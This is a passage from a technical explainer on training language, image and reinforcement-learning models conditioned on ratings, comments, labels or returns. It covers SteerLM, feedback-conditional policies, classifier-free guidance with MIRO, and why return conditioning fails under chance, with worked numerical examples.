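Most of these averages vary by half a point to a point between repeated runs, so the table doesn't show a clear difference between conditioning and filtering. Korbak and colleagues did find one when they measured how far each model's predictions had moved from those of GPT-3, a far more capable model. By this measure, filtering did worst of all the methods on two of the three tasks. Conditioning did less well on code, where only the filtered model solved as many problems as the ordinary one when given 100 attempts at each. There is therefore a fair case for keeping and marking bad examples in general text, though these experiments favour removing them from code.

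The markers helped more the earlier they were added. Models trained with them throughout had a personal-information score of 0.0013 (lower is better). When Korbak and colleagues added the markers only for the second half of pretraining, the score was 0.0018, and when they added them only for the last tenth, it was 0.0023. In a summary of the work, they suggest that learning good behaviour from scratch is easier than unlearning bad behaviour, though they call the evidence circumstantial. They also expect RLHF to need less data to turn a model into a usable assistant, so they see marking pretraining text as a way to reduce the amount of RLHF, not replace it.

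Marking all the pretraining text may be unnecessary. Korbak and colleagues point to Google's PaLM 2, a much larger model, whose developers got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the text. The "good" marker also doesn't make a model safe against a determined user. When another language model searched for prompts that would draw out bad text, it found increasingly effective ones for all five methods and was still improving on them after ten rounds.

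### Several ratings at once

A good-or-bad mark combines every quality into one rating. SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses separate ratings for attributes such as quality, helpfulness, humour and creativity. People first rate a set of answers on every attribute. Developers use those ratings to train an attribute prediction model, a score model with several outputs, which then rates larger collections of existing answers. They then train the language model to produce each answer from the question and the answer's ratings. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) describes an optional last stage, in which the trained model generates new answers and trains on those as well.

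The user sets attributes such as humour and creativity by writing the desired values into the input. Someone might set both to the maximum for a wedding toast and to zero for a question about tax. The same model can handle both requests, whereas a model trained to maximise one combined score has a fixed balance between being funny and being useful.

*HelpSteer* (2023) applied the method to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and used the 13-billion-parameter version to predict the attributes. Each of the nine attributes was scored from 0 to 4, which allows 5⁹, or nearly two million, combinations. No collection of rated answers comes close to covering them all. Attributes also tend to rise and fall together, so some combinations, such as very helpful answers of very low quality, must be scarce even in a large dataset. The network has to generalize to unusual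 combinations from more common ones.

In the original training, the model learns to imitate answers that go with certain ratings, but nobody tests whether its own answers would earn the ratings in the request. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes this gap and a second version, SteerLM 2.0, that addresses it. The original model generates several answers to a request, and the attribute model estimates how likely each one is to have the requested ratings. Further training then moves the language model directly towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives, which the first version relied on imitation to reach. Suppose an unsteered model gives three answers equal probability, and their chances of matching the requested ratings are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that followed the rule exactly would give them 60%, 30% and 10% of the probability.

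*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* compared SteerLM with a model trained on short written feedback from GPT-3.5. On conversations with an assistant, the SteerLM model drifted far from the model it started from and its perplexity became very large, while the model trained on written feedback stayed close to its starting point. However, the comparison used a reimplementation of SteerLM that obtained the answers and ratings differently from the original, which may explain SteerLM's poor results.

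### Written comments

Ratings let users adjust only the attributes that the developers thought to include, whereas comments let them request anything a reader might remark on. Luo and colleagues call the model they trained on comments a feedback-conditional policy.

Luo and colleagues had another reason for preferring comments to numerical ratings. An image generator trained on pictures of bananas on tables and people surfing can draw a banana on a surfboard, because it has learned what the parts of the caption mean. The researchers hope that a language model can combine comments in the same way. Few answers in the data may have received wholehearted praise, but many will have received comments such as "correct but long-winded" or "concise but wrong". A model that has already learned English could combine the two compliments to produce an answer that is both correct and concise. A new reward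 token, by contrast, has no meaning for the model until the model has been trained with it.

The first stage of training uses a fixed set of answers. Luo and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and a collection of 251,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. The researchers discarded any problem whose answers were all right or all wrong, and picked one right and one wrong answer for each of the others. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then acted as the reader and commented on both. Each training example starts with the comment, between special tokens that mark its start and end, followed by the problem and the answer. The model learns to predict the answer in the same way whether the comment is positive or negative.

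The second stage adds new answers from the model. In each round, the model receives about 2,000 problems, each with a favourable comment drawn from a pool, and writes four answers per problem. GPT-5-nano comments on every answer, and the model trains on the answers with these new comments in place of the ones it was given. If the model was asked for a "correct and clear" answer but wrote a muddled and wrong one, that answer becomes an example of what earns the comment "muddled and wrong". This is Schmidhuber's relabelling with comments in place of returns. Over many rounds, the model learns which of its habits don't earn favourable comments.

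The table gives the results of the comparison with filtering and maximising for each test, as percentages of problems solved. The maximising method was GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that generates a group of answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. It used numerical scores that GPT-5-nano gave in the same reply as its comments.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
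|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 6.7 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 27.0 |
| Filtering, fixed answers | 13.3 | 3.3 | 69.2 | 32.4 | 33.8 | 30.4 |
| Comments, fixed answers | 7.5 | 3.3 | 68.7 | 32.1 | 32.4 | 28.8 |
| GRPO | 20.0 | 13.3 | 75.7 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| Comments, after the rounds | 25.0 | 7.5 | 76.5 | 45.8 | 38.8 | 38.7 |

The two best methods perform about equally well. Each beats the other on some tests, and their averages differ by 0.3, far less than the differences within the columns. Results were similar on three tests of general reasoning, with 47.8% for comments after the rounds and 47.5% for filtering followed by GRPO.

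Putting the label before the answer matters. Critique fine-tuning, an existing method, uses the opposite order, so the model reads the answer and learns to write the comment. With the same comments from GPT-5-nano, this method lowered the average mathematics score from 27.0% to 9.1%. It can work well when the critiques are detailed, but these were short and general, and learning to write them taught the model little about solving problems.

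After the first stage of training, Luo and colleagues tried two other requests on MATH500 besides the glowing and scathing comments. They ran the same test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's own tuned version of the model, instructing it to write an answer that would receive the comment.

| Requested comment | Correct, comment-trained | Correct, Instruct | Answers with code, comment-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
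| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 76.2% | 22.7% |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 77.5% | 46.3% |
| Correct, with unnecessary code | 53.9% | 76.6% | 74.3% |
| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 77.4% | 55.6% |

The comment-trained model follows the request, while the Instruct model ignores it. But accuracy falls by 7 and 15 points on two requests that differ from the first mainly in style and still ask for a correct answer. The formula would predict this if wordy answers, or answers with stray code, were more often wrong in the training data. The model reproduces the traits that usually accompany a comment, as well as what the comment literally says. The Instruct model is also more accurate in every row, so at this stage training on comments has made the model easier to control but not better at mathematics than ordinary tuning does.

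Luo and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite support their claim that the method needs no answer checker, no conversion to scores and no filtering of the data. GPT-5-nano saw the correct final answer before it commented, so its verdicts on correctness were more reliable than most readers' would be. They also discarded problems whose answers were all right or all wrong, which is a kind of filtering, and used numerical scores to decide which comments went into the favourable pool. The default setup in their follow-up tests reached 35.3%, and the 38.7% came from collecting more answers per round and making four updates on them instead of one.

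The comments were not very detailed either. The instructions to GPT-5-nano limited its summary to adjectives and adverbs, and told it not to mention where an answer had gone wrong. The resulting comments resemble SteerLM ratings put into words (accurate, clear, concise) and don't identify specific mistakes, such as a sign error in the third line. Whether more specific comments would help more is still an open question, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* observes that no theory yet predicts when verbal feedback works better than a score. Cheaper comments in the style of an ordinary user did somewhat worse, and comments that praised brevity could make the answers shorter with each round.

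### Smaller and larger models

*Efficient Multitask Learning in Small Language Models Through Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language model with 104 million parameters, trained for Adobe, the design software company. It turns a few keywords, such as "birthday" and "balloon", into a full description for an image generator or a design template. Llama-3, a model about 80 times larger, generated 52 million training examples. Each example began with its length in words and included a marker for the type of output, so the user can set both.

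The model controlled length very well. For targets of 10, 20, 30 and 35 words, between 93% and 98% of the descriptions were within two words of the request. Length is easy to condition on because, unlike a reader's opinion, it can be measured by a program without error and had plenty of training examples at each value in the range.

Lin and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how well the descriptions matched the keywords, on a scale from 1 to 10. The small model scored 7.94 for images and 7.79 for templates, almost identical to Llama-3's 7.93 and 7.79 when neither had examples in the prompt. With examples in the prompt, the best of the larger models reached 8.29 and 8.35. The small model's relevance comes from Llama-3's examples, and upside-down reinforcement learning probably contributed little to it. Lin and colleagues describe how to add a relevance score to the command, but they did not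 do so. Their study therefore supports using commands to control measurable properties but does not test whether commands can control quality.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the good and bad markers of Korbak and colleagues to 844 labels and a 3-billion-parameter model. Their labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of content. They ran an existing model over the training text and recorded which features were active in each stretch of roughly 256 tokens. They then trained the new model to predict each stretch from the preceding text and a selection of labels, some for features that were present and some for features that were absent. The training principle is the same, although these labels describe what a passage contains rather than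 how much a reader liked it.

Srivastava and colleagues found that a network may ignore its command when the observation already predicts the action. Language models have the same problem, since the previous paragraph usually helps predict the next. Castillo and colleagues cut up documents and spliced the pieces together, so that the earlier text became less useful for prediction and the labels more useful. They also gave the labels a separate network, whose contents the text-generating part of the model can read but not change. When the user makes no request, the model predicts suitable labels for the next stretch of text and follows them.

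They tested steering with 100 concepts and ten instructions for each, and an AI judge scored how strongly the concept appeared in each reply. The main comparison was with Pythia, an older open model of similar size, which they tuned on much the same conversations.

- The new model expressed the concepts more strongly than Pythia did under any of four methods that steer a finished model.
- It also beat a version of Pythia that they had tuned in the style of SteerLM, with a list of labels and levels in the prompt.
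- It lost to a version of Pythia that they had tuned to follow a plain written instruction to include the concept.

The last result weakens the case for elaborate labels, because a sentence in the prompt is the simplest way to make a request. The separate channel had a clearer advantage when someone added text to the prompt to undo the steering, because it kept more of its effect than the other methods did.

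The new model did somewhat worse than the tuned Pythia on tests of general ability. It answered 35.0% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 38.6% for Pythia, and 55.0% against 59.6% on the easier part of a science test. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to the small supply of labelled text, which the model went through nearly ten times during training. They estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computing as the pretraining run. Korbak and colleagues had thought labelling would take little computing, but they needed only one score per sentence, which a small score model can supply.

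## How can ratings steer an image generator?

Most image generators run the whole picture through the same network many times. If the generator conditions on a score, the network receives the score on every run, so a developer can compare its predictions under a high score and a low one, and exaggerate the difference. This technique, called guidance, can give the requested score a stronger effect on the picture than it had in the training data.

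### From noise to picture

Diffusion models and flow models both learn to undo noise. Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?*, set out the usual recipe for a flow model. Training mixes a picture with random noise:

> noisy picture = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

At t = 0 the picture is clean, and at t = 1 only noise remains. The network receives the noisy picture and t, and learns to predict noise − picture, which is the direction in which the picture gets noisier. To generate a picture, a program starts from pure noise, takes a small step against the predicted direction, and repeats until t reaches 0. Diffusion models mix picture and noise in different proportions and usually predict the noise itself, but they also start from noise and remove it step by step.

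Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and its noise value is −0.4. Halfway between the picture and the noise, at t = 0.5, the noisy pixel is 0.2, and the direction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Moving back to t = 0 adds 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and recovers the 0.8. One step is enough here because the direction is exact. In practice, many different pictures could have produced the same noisy image, and the network's best prediction is the average direction over all of them. Early predictions therefore point towards a blur. Each step makes some of these pictures less likely, so the average becomes sharper.

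A caption or a score changes which pictures count in that average. With the caption "a dog on a snowy hill", the prediction points towards pictures of dogs in snow, and adding a high beauty score makes it point towards attractive pictures of them. A text model first turns the caption into a list of tokens, each a row of numbers that the image network can use at every step. MIRO, the image generator with seven scores, turns each score into a token and adds it to the caption's list, without changing the training task.

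### Guidance step by step

Plain conditioning usually works badly in diffusion models. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, note that even large models tend to produce incoherent pictures that stray from the prompt, for reasons that remain unclear. An early remedy used a separate classifier to push each step towards the requested kind of picture. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, showed that the generator could do this alone if it learned to predict both with and without the request. Developers usually arrange this by leaving out the caption for some of the training examples. Each step of generation then has four parts:

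1. Predict the direction under the request, such as a high score.
2. Predict it again for the same noisy picture, with a low score or no request.
3. Subtract the second prediction from the first to find what the request contributes.
4. Multiply that difference by a strength γ, add it to the second prediction, and take the step.

> guided direction = low + γ × (high − low)

If the low prediction for a pixel is 0.5 and the high one is 0.7, a strength of 1 gives 0.7, which is ordinary conditioning. A strength of 2 gives 0.9, which is beyond both predictions. This method requires a second run of the network at each step.

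In terms of Bayes' rule, guidance is supposed to raise the second factor to the power γ:

> p(output) × p(score | output)^γ

In the story collection from earlier, 80% of the stories were plain and 20% were polished. Readers gave five stars to 10% of the plain stories and 60% of the polished ones.

| Power γ | Plain | Polished | Polished share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no request) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 20% |
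| 1 (conditioning) | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 | 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 | 0.2 × 0.216 = 0.0432 | 98% |

Squaring the factor is like asking for a story that two readers would independently give five stars. A plain story has a 1% chance of that and a polished one 36%, so the share of polished stories rises from 60% to 90%. This change requires only a different γ, with no new examples or training.

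The 90% is an approximation, however, because guidance doesn't in general sample from this formula, as Bradley and Nakkiran prove. The rule holds for the noisy pictures at each value of t, but sharpening a noisy distribution gives a different result from adding noise to a sharpened one, so the steps don't end at the distribution the formula gives. In one example, outputs in general follow a bell curve with a variance of 2, and outputs that fit the request follow one with the same centre and a variance of 1. With γ = 2, the formula gives a variance of 0.67, while guidance gives 0.58 if the program adds a little fresh noise at each step and 0.50 if it doesn't. With γ = 5, the three variances are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.06. In this example, guidance narrows the outputs more than the formula would, and the gap grows as γ increases.

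Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solve a richer case exactly. The outputs for a request form several clusters (dogs seen from the front and dogs seen from the side, say), and the outputs without a request form a single smooth blob around them. This reverses the usual textbook account, in which there are many clusters of outputs and the request selects one. They argue that their version is closer to real models, because a model produces cruder pictures without a caption than with one.

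Guidance then moves each cluster away from the centre of the blob, which exaggerates the cluster's distinctive features. It also draws the outputs towards the picture the model would generate from all zeros instead of random noise. This second effect has a limit, so the outputs become less varied but not identical. Pfrommer and colleagues found both effects in large pretrained image models.

### Quality tags in captions

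The simplest way to give an image generator a score is to write it in the caption, and communities that build on open models have done this for years. *Pony Diffusion V6* is a version of the open model Stable Diffusion XL, tuned mainly for cartoon and animal characters. Its author rated a sample of the roughly 2.6 million training images by hand, according to personal taste, and trained a small model to rate the rest. The highest-rated images got the tag "score_9" in their captions, so a user who types that tag is asking for a picture the author would have liked.

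The recommended prompt for V6 starts with "score_9, score_8_up, score_7_up" and continues down to "score_4_up", followed by a description of the picture. Earlier versions needed only "score_9". According to the model's page, the long string is the result of a training issue that the developer noticed too late to correct, and "score_9" alone now has a much weaker effect. The network had presumably learned to associate good pictures with the whole string.

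Other open models rate images with words instead of numbers. Animagine XL 3.1, an anime generator, used "masterpiece" for images above the 95th percentile of its scores and "best quality" for those between the 85th and the 95th. Users can also put low-quality words in a negative prompt, which replaces the empty caption in guidance, so that the program contrasts good pictures with bad ones instead of with pictures in general.

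### Scoring the caption's match

Web images often have captions that don't describe them, and developers have usually filtered these images out. The makers of LAION-5B, a large public collection, kept only about 10% of the 50 billion image-caption pairs they gathered. *Don't drop your samples! Coherence-aware training benefits Conditional diffusion* (Dufour, Besnier and colleagues, 2024) introduces coherence-aware diffusion, which keeps all the images because even a badly captioned one shows what images look like. The method uses CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to score how well each image matches its caption. It then sorts the scores into eight equal groups and gives the image generator each image's group as a number from 0 to 1.

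The score controls how closely the image follows the caption. With the prompt "an armchair in the shape of an avocado" and a score of 1, the model produced a matching image. At lower scores the avocado features disappeared first, and eventually the object no longer looked like a chair. In a version trained on labelled photographs, a score of 0 produced pictures of random classes. A low score therefore provides the second prediction that guidance needs, so developers don't have to leave out captions during training.

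They compared this with three other ways of handling the same data. FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so a lower score is better.

| Treatment of poorly matched captions | FID | CLIP match to prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the problem | 91.9 | 25.96 |
| Give poor matches less weight | 98.3 | 25.15 |
| Discard the three lowest groups | 85.8 | 26.52 |
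| Keep everything and input the score | 69.4 | 26.16 |

Filtering scored slightly higher on CLIP's measure of how well images match their prompts, but the 36 participants in a user study preferred the coherence-aware model's images for quality in 95% of votes and for match to the prompt in 89%. The study used only ten pairs of images for each rival method, so the exact percentages aren't reliable, but the margin is very wide.

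Dufour and colleagues also found that too much guidance made the pictures easier to recognise but almost interchangeable. On labelled photographs, FID was best with a γ of 2. When they raised γ to about 20, nearly every malamute had the same pose with its tongue hanging out, and nearly every ice cream was one white scoop with a red filling.

### Seven scores for every image

MIRO, which has the same lead author, extends the method from one score to seven. Dufour and colleagues ran a separate model for each score over 16 million captioned images. One model rates beauty. Three (HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward) predict which pictures people prefer for a given prompt. Two check whether the picture matches the caption, and the last checks scientific accuracy.

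An aesthetic score predicts how attractive people would find an image. Unlike the other ratings, it doesn't depend on the caption, so a beautiful picture of the wrong thing gets a high score. NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Classifier* describes a common design, in which a small network takes CLIP's numerical summary of an image and predicts the score on a scale from 0 to 10.

The seven models use different scales, so Dufour and colleagues sort the images by each score and divide each sorted list into bins with equal numbers of images. The top bin for each score then has plenty of examples, as in Quark. There are fewer examples of each combination of scores, as with SteerLM's ratings. If each score had ten bins and the scores were unrelated, only one or two of the 16 million images would be in the top bin for all seven. The actual number is higher because the real scores tend to rise together.

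Training uses every image with its seven bins. The user can then set each score anywhere from 0 to 1. By default, MIRO sets all seven scores to the maximum, and guidance contrasts this with all seven at the minimum. Contrasting high with low steers more strongly than contrasting high with no request. In the story collection, with γ = 2, the high-low contrast multiplies the five-star shares of 40% and 60% by each type's odds of getting five stars, 0.1/0.9 for plain stories and 0.6/0.4 for polished ones. The polished share becomes 95%, compared with 90% when high is contrasted with no request. Dufour and colleagues present a theorem that their guidance samples from exactly this kind of distribution, but the proof relies on the step from noisy pictures to finished ones that fails in Bradley and Nakkiran's example.

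The generator is small, with 0.36 billion parameters, and makes images 256 pixels wide. Dufour and colleagues compared it with a baseline that had the same design and training data but no scores. MIRO reached the baseline's final aesthetic score in one nineteenth of the training steps. The speed-up was 6.2 times for HPSv2, 3.5 times for PickScore and 3.3 times for ImageReward. Part of this gain comes from asking MIRO for high-scoring images. The baseline imitates the whole range of its training images, while MIRO is asked for images from the top of that range, so it can beat the baseline's average aesthetic score without having learned to draw any better. MIRO also seems to learn faster. For the prompt "a tiger in a tuxedo", it drew a convincing tiger after 50,000 steps and the baseline needed 200,000, although single prompts are weaker evidence than averages.

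GenEval is a better test of whether the seven training scores help with anything besides themselves, because it was not one of them. It checks whether pictures contain the objects, numbers, colours and positions that the prompt specifies. MIRO raised the overall result from 52 to 57, and most of the gain came from harder prompts. Results rose from 55 to 68 for pictures of two objects and from 29 to 38 for matching colours to objects. They hardly changed for position and fell from 94 to 92 for single objects.

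### What happens with beauty alone

Dufour and colleagues also trained models on one score at a time, and on all but one.

| Scores used in training | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 52 | 5.18 | 0.52 |
| Aesthetic only | 33 | 6.65 | 0.00 |
| ImageReward only | 57 | 5.31 | 1.04 |
| Caption match (CLIP) only | 57 | 5.04 | 0.73 |
| Scientific accuracy only | 58 | 4.62 | 0.56 |
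| All seven (MIRO) | 57 | 6.28 | 1.06 |
| All except aesthetic | 63 | 5.05 | 1.03 |

The model conditioned on beauty alone made the most beautiful pictures but was by far the worst at following prompts. When asked for a single object, it failed about a quarter of the time, and its counting score was half the baseline's.

Guidance probably explains much of this. In ordinary guidance, the second prediction has no caption, so the difference between the two predictions strengthens the caption's effect. In the aesthetics-only model, both predictions have the same caption and differ only in beauty, so guidance strengthens beauty but not the caption's effect. A caption-match score avoids this problem because its low setting means "this caption doesn't fit", and moving away from that setting strengthens the caption's effect.

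Most of the single-score models in the table do as well on GenEval as MIRO, so following prompts does not require all seven scores. The advantage of combining them is that MIRO's images are nearly as beautiful as those of the aesthetics-only model, without that model's collapse in accuracy. Including the aesthetic score still lowers accuracy somewhat, since leaving it out raises GenEval from 57 to 63.

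### Turning one dial down

Users can avoid that drawback without retraining the model. Dufour and colleagues showed this with a second version of MIRO, in which half the training captions were long descriptions written by a language model. Better captions alone raised the baseline from 52 to 57 on GenEval, as much as the seven scores did, and the two together raised it to 68. Degeorge and colleagues found that captions had an even larger effect when they trained only on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs. One of their models scored 0.55 on GenEval's 0-to-1 scale with detailed captions, up from 0.17 with captions that gave only the class name.

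With the other six dials at the maximum, lowering the aesthetic dial from 1 to 0.625 raised the second MIRO's GenEval score from 68 to 75. The position score rose from 46 to 58 and the counting score from 61 to 71. The aesthetic score fell from 6.28 to 5.24, close to the original baseline. Lowering the dial further reduced the GenEval score, so some pressure towards attractive pictures seems to help with composition. Dufour and colleagues chose 0.625 by trying several settings on GenEval itself, so the 75 is probably a little too high.

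A user can also isolate a single quality by changing the low request. If the high request is 1 for everything and the low request is 1 for everything except beauty, the other six scores cancel in the subtraction. Guidance then pushes only towards beauty, while the high request still sets the other six scores to 1.

### The comparison with a much larger model

FLUX-dev, a 2024 model from Black Forest Labs, has 12 billion parameters, about 33 times as many as MIRO. The table uses the version of MIRO with long captions. For the last column, MIRO generated 128 pictures per prompt, and the score model named in each row picked the best one.

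| | FLUX-dev | MIRO | MIRO, aesthetic dial at 0.625 | MIRO, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 67 | 68 | 75 | 63 to 75, depending on the picker |
| Aesthetic score | 6.56 | 6.28 | 5.24 | 6.81 |
| ImageReward | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| HPSv2 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| PickScore | 0.229 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.229 |
| Computing per prompt (trillions of operations) | 1,540 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 532 |

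MIRO, the smaller model, follows prompts slightly better than FLUX-dev, or clearly better with the lower aesthetic setting. It scored only 57 with ordinary captions, so this advantage depends on the long captions as well as the scores. FLUX-dev stays ahead on all four measures of beauty and preference unless MIRO's output is the best of 128 attempts, and in that case the same model is used both to select the image and to score it. The selection method also affects accuracy. Selecting by beauty lowers the GenEval score to 63, and selecting by ImageReward raises it to 75.

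Dufour and colleagues say MIRO surpasses FLUX-dev with 370 times less training compute. That figure actually compares the computing needed to generate a picture, which is 1,540 for FLUX-dev and 4.16 for MIRO. MIRO needs less partly because its pictures are small. Making 128 attempts at a picture with MIRO takes only about a third of the computing FLUX-dev needs for one.

Scoring the images took fairly little computing time. All seven scores for 16 million images took 369 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, less than half the time needed to write the new captions. The model that answers questions about each picture accounted for 238 of those hours. A short period of training with scores also gives most of the benefit. When Dufour and colleagues trained a model without scores for 450,000 steps and added them only for the last 50,000, it reached 56 on GenEval and 6.22 for beauty, almost the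 same as with scores throughout. The gap was larger on ImageReward, at 0.88 against 1.06. Korbak and colleagues had found that adding their good and bad markers late did more harm, but they were trying to keep a language model from learning unwanted behaviour, whereas an image generator that can already draw mainly needs to learn what the scores mean.

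## Why does asking for a high return fail when luck is involved?

A return depends partly on the agent's actions and partly on chance. A model trained on recorded returns can't separate the two, so when a user asks for a high return, it imitates lucky episodes as well as skilful ones. The result can be worse than plain imitation of the data, and more data doesn't help.

### The gambling example

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a one-step task. The agent chooses between a certain gain of 1 point and two gambles that lose points on average. The recorded episodes come from an agent that chose at random, so each action accounts for a third of them. The better gamble wins 1 point half the time and loses 6 the other half, for an average of −2.5.

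| Action | Share of all episodes | Chance of a return of 1 | Share of episodes with a return of 1 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure payment | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Better gamble | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | −2.5 |
| Worse gamble | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

A perfectly trained model that is asked for a return of 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time. Its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17, although it could have earned 1 every time. More training episodes would only make its estimate of that one-third probability more precise.

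Asking for a return of 1 fails here because the episodes with that label include only the gambles that won, while the losing gambles have a different label. Filtering the data to keep only episodes with a return of 1 causes the same problem, because it discards the losses. A method that predicts the average return of each action avoids this problem by counting both wins and losses.

Paster and colleagues prove a general version of this. A perfectly trained policy can reliably meet a goal only if knowing that an episode met the goal reveals nothing about the environment's random outcomes. If that condition holds and the goal appears in the data, the policy can reliably meet it. The condition holds for "take the sure payment" but not for "earn 1 point", because if an agent gambled and earned 1 point, the gamble must have paid off.

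In a world without chance, any return reached once can be reached again by repeating the same actions. The Atari games and simulated robots used to test Decision Transformer involve little chance, which helps explain why the problem didn't show up there. TakeCover may have been an exception, because its monsters appear at random.

### Conditioning on a group's average

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes. It has three stages:

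1. A neural network sorts the episodes into groups. A second network tries to predict what the environment will do next, and the first is trained to make its group labels useless for that prediction. The labels must still help to predict the agent's actions, since otherwise the network could put every episode in one group.
2. Another network learns the average return of each group.
3. The policy trains in the usual way, with the group's average as the label.

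In the gambling task, a good grouping puts each action in its own group. The winning and losing gambles then share the label −2.5, and only the sure payment has the label 1.

The table shows each method's best average return, scaled so that 1 is the most any policy can achieve. CQL is the return-predicting method that Decision Transformer had competed with on robots and Atari.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
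|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Connect Four, the opponent fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time, so an agent that keeps stacking pieces there sometimes wins by luck. Decision Transformer's score in this game is uncertain because Paster and colleagues list 0.8 in their table but write that return conditioning never got above 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of games. ESPER scored higher than both figures.

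The third task is a simplified version of 2048, a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The agent earns 1 point if it builds a tile worth 128. Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them. ESPER improved with more data, and changing its target varied its success rate from about 30% to 80%.

ESPER's weak point is its first stage, where the two networks train against each other. This makes the results sensitive to the settings, and the grouping may fail if the second network can't learn to predict the environment well. Different runs can also produce different groups.

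### How much chance is too much?

Few real tasks are completely predictable, so it matters how quickly performance falls as chance enters. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on the damage:

> average requested return − average obtained return ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

- H is the number of steps in an episode. Each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return is also H.
- ε is the highest probability, at any step, that the reward or the next state differs from the usual result of that action.
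- α is the smallest share of recorded episodes, from any starting state, that achieve the requested return.

The result also assumes unlimited data, a perfectly trained policy, and a target return that falls by the amount of each reward the agent receives, as in Decision Transformer.

Suppose an episode has 10 steps, 10% of episodes reach the target, and each step has a 1% chance of something unusual happening. The limit is then 0.01 × (10 + 2) × 100 = 12, which guarantees nothing because no return can exceed 10. If the chance is 0.1%, the limit is 1.2, which is a useful guarantee.

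Such a small change matters because it affects how many successes luck could explain. If each step has a 1% chance of an unusual event, nearly 10% of episodes contain at least one. Only 10% of episodes reach the target, so luck could account for almost all of those successes. With a 0.1% chance, about 1% of episodes contain an unusual event, so luck could account for at most a tenth of the successes. Luck can explain a larger share when the requested return is rarer.

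Actual performance may be much better than the limit, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues give examples that come within a constant factor of it. In one, the first action always gives a reward of 1 − ε, and the second gives 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the data contain both actions equally often. Plain imitation then gets an average reward of 0.5. A policy asked for a return of 1 always takes the second action, because the first never gives exactly 1, so its average reward is only 0.1.

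A user could fix that by asking for 0.9. In another of their examples, no target works. The good action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad action does so with probability 0.1, but the recorded agent chose the bad action 90% of the time. 100 episodes would give these results:

| | Episodes | Return of 1 | Return of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good action | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Bad action | 90 | 9 | 81 |

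A policy asked for a return of 1 chooses each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average, while always taking the good action earns 0.9 on average. Asking for 0, the only other return in the data, leads to the bad action 81 times out of 82.

### Repeating the training

Upside-down reinforcement learning alternates between training and acting, but later rounds of training may not correct the error. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*. Their proof includes a case where the agent starts with the best possible policy and training makes it worse.

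The agent in this example has one step to reach place A or place B, and receives each command equally often. The action "go to A" leads to A 60% of the time and to B 40% of the time, and "go to B" does the reverse. The best policy always takes the action that matches the command, and it succeeds 60% of the time.

We now train for one round on that policy's episodes. Of the episodes that end in B, 60% began with "go to B" and 40% with "go to A". Relabelling treats them all as examples of how to reach B, so the new policy takes the wrong action 40% of the time. Its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, barely better than choosing at random, and further rounds don't change it. Štrupl and colleagues use "diverge" to mean this kind of failure, in which the policy settles on behaviour that isn't optimal.

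The proof applies whenever two commands call for different actions at the last step and every action has some chance of fulfilling either command. It assumes unlimited data and leaves out one part of Srivastava and colleagues' algorithm, the replay buffer that keeps only the best episodes. The proof rules out a general guarantee, but their algorithm had worked well on several tasks with some randomness.

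Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) try to explain those successes in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*. They prove that repeated training finds the best policy in a fully predictable environment and comes close to it in a nearly predictable one. The long-run version of the second result requires extra conditions, such as a single best policy in the predictable version of the environment, unless every round mixes some random actions into the policy. The proofs cover only small environments with a finite number of states, and again assume unlimited data.

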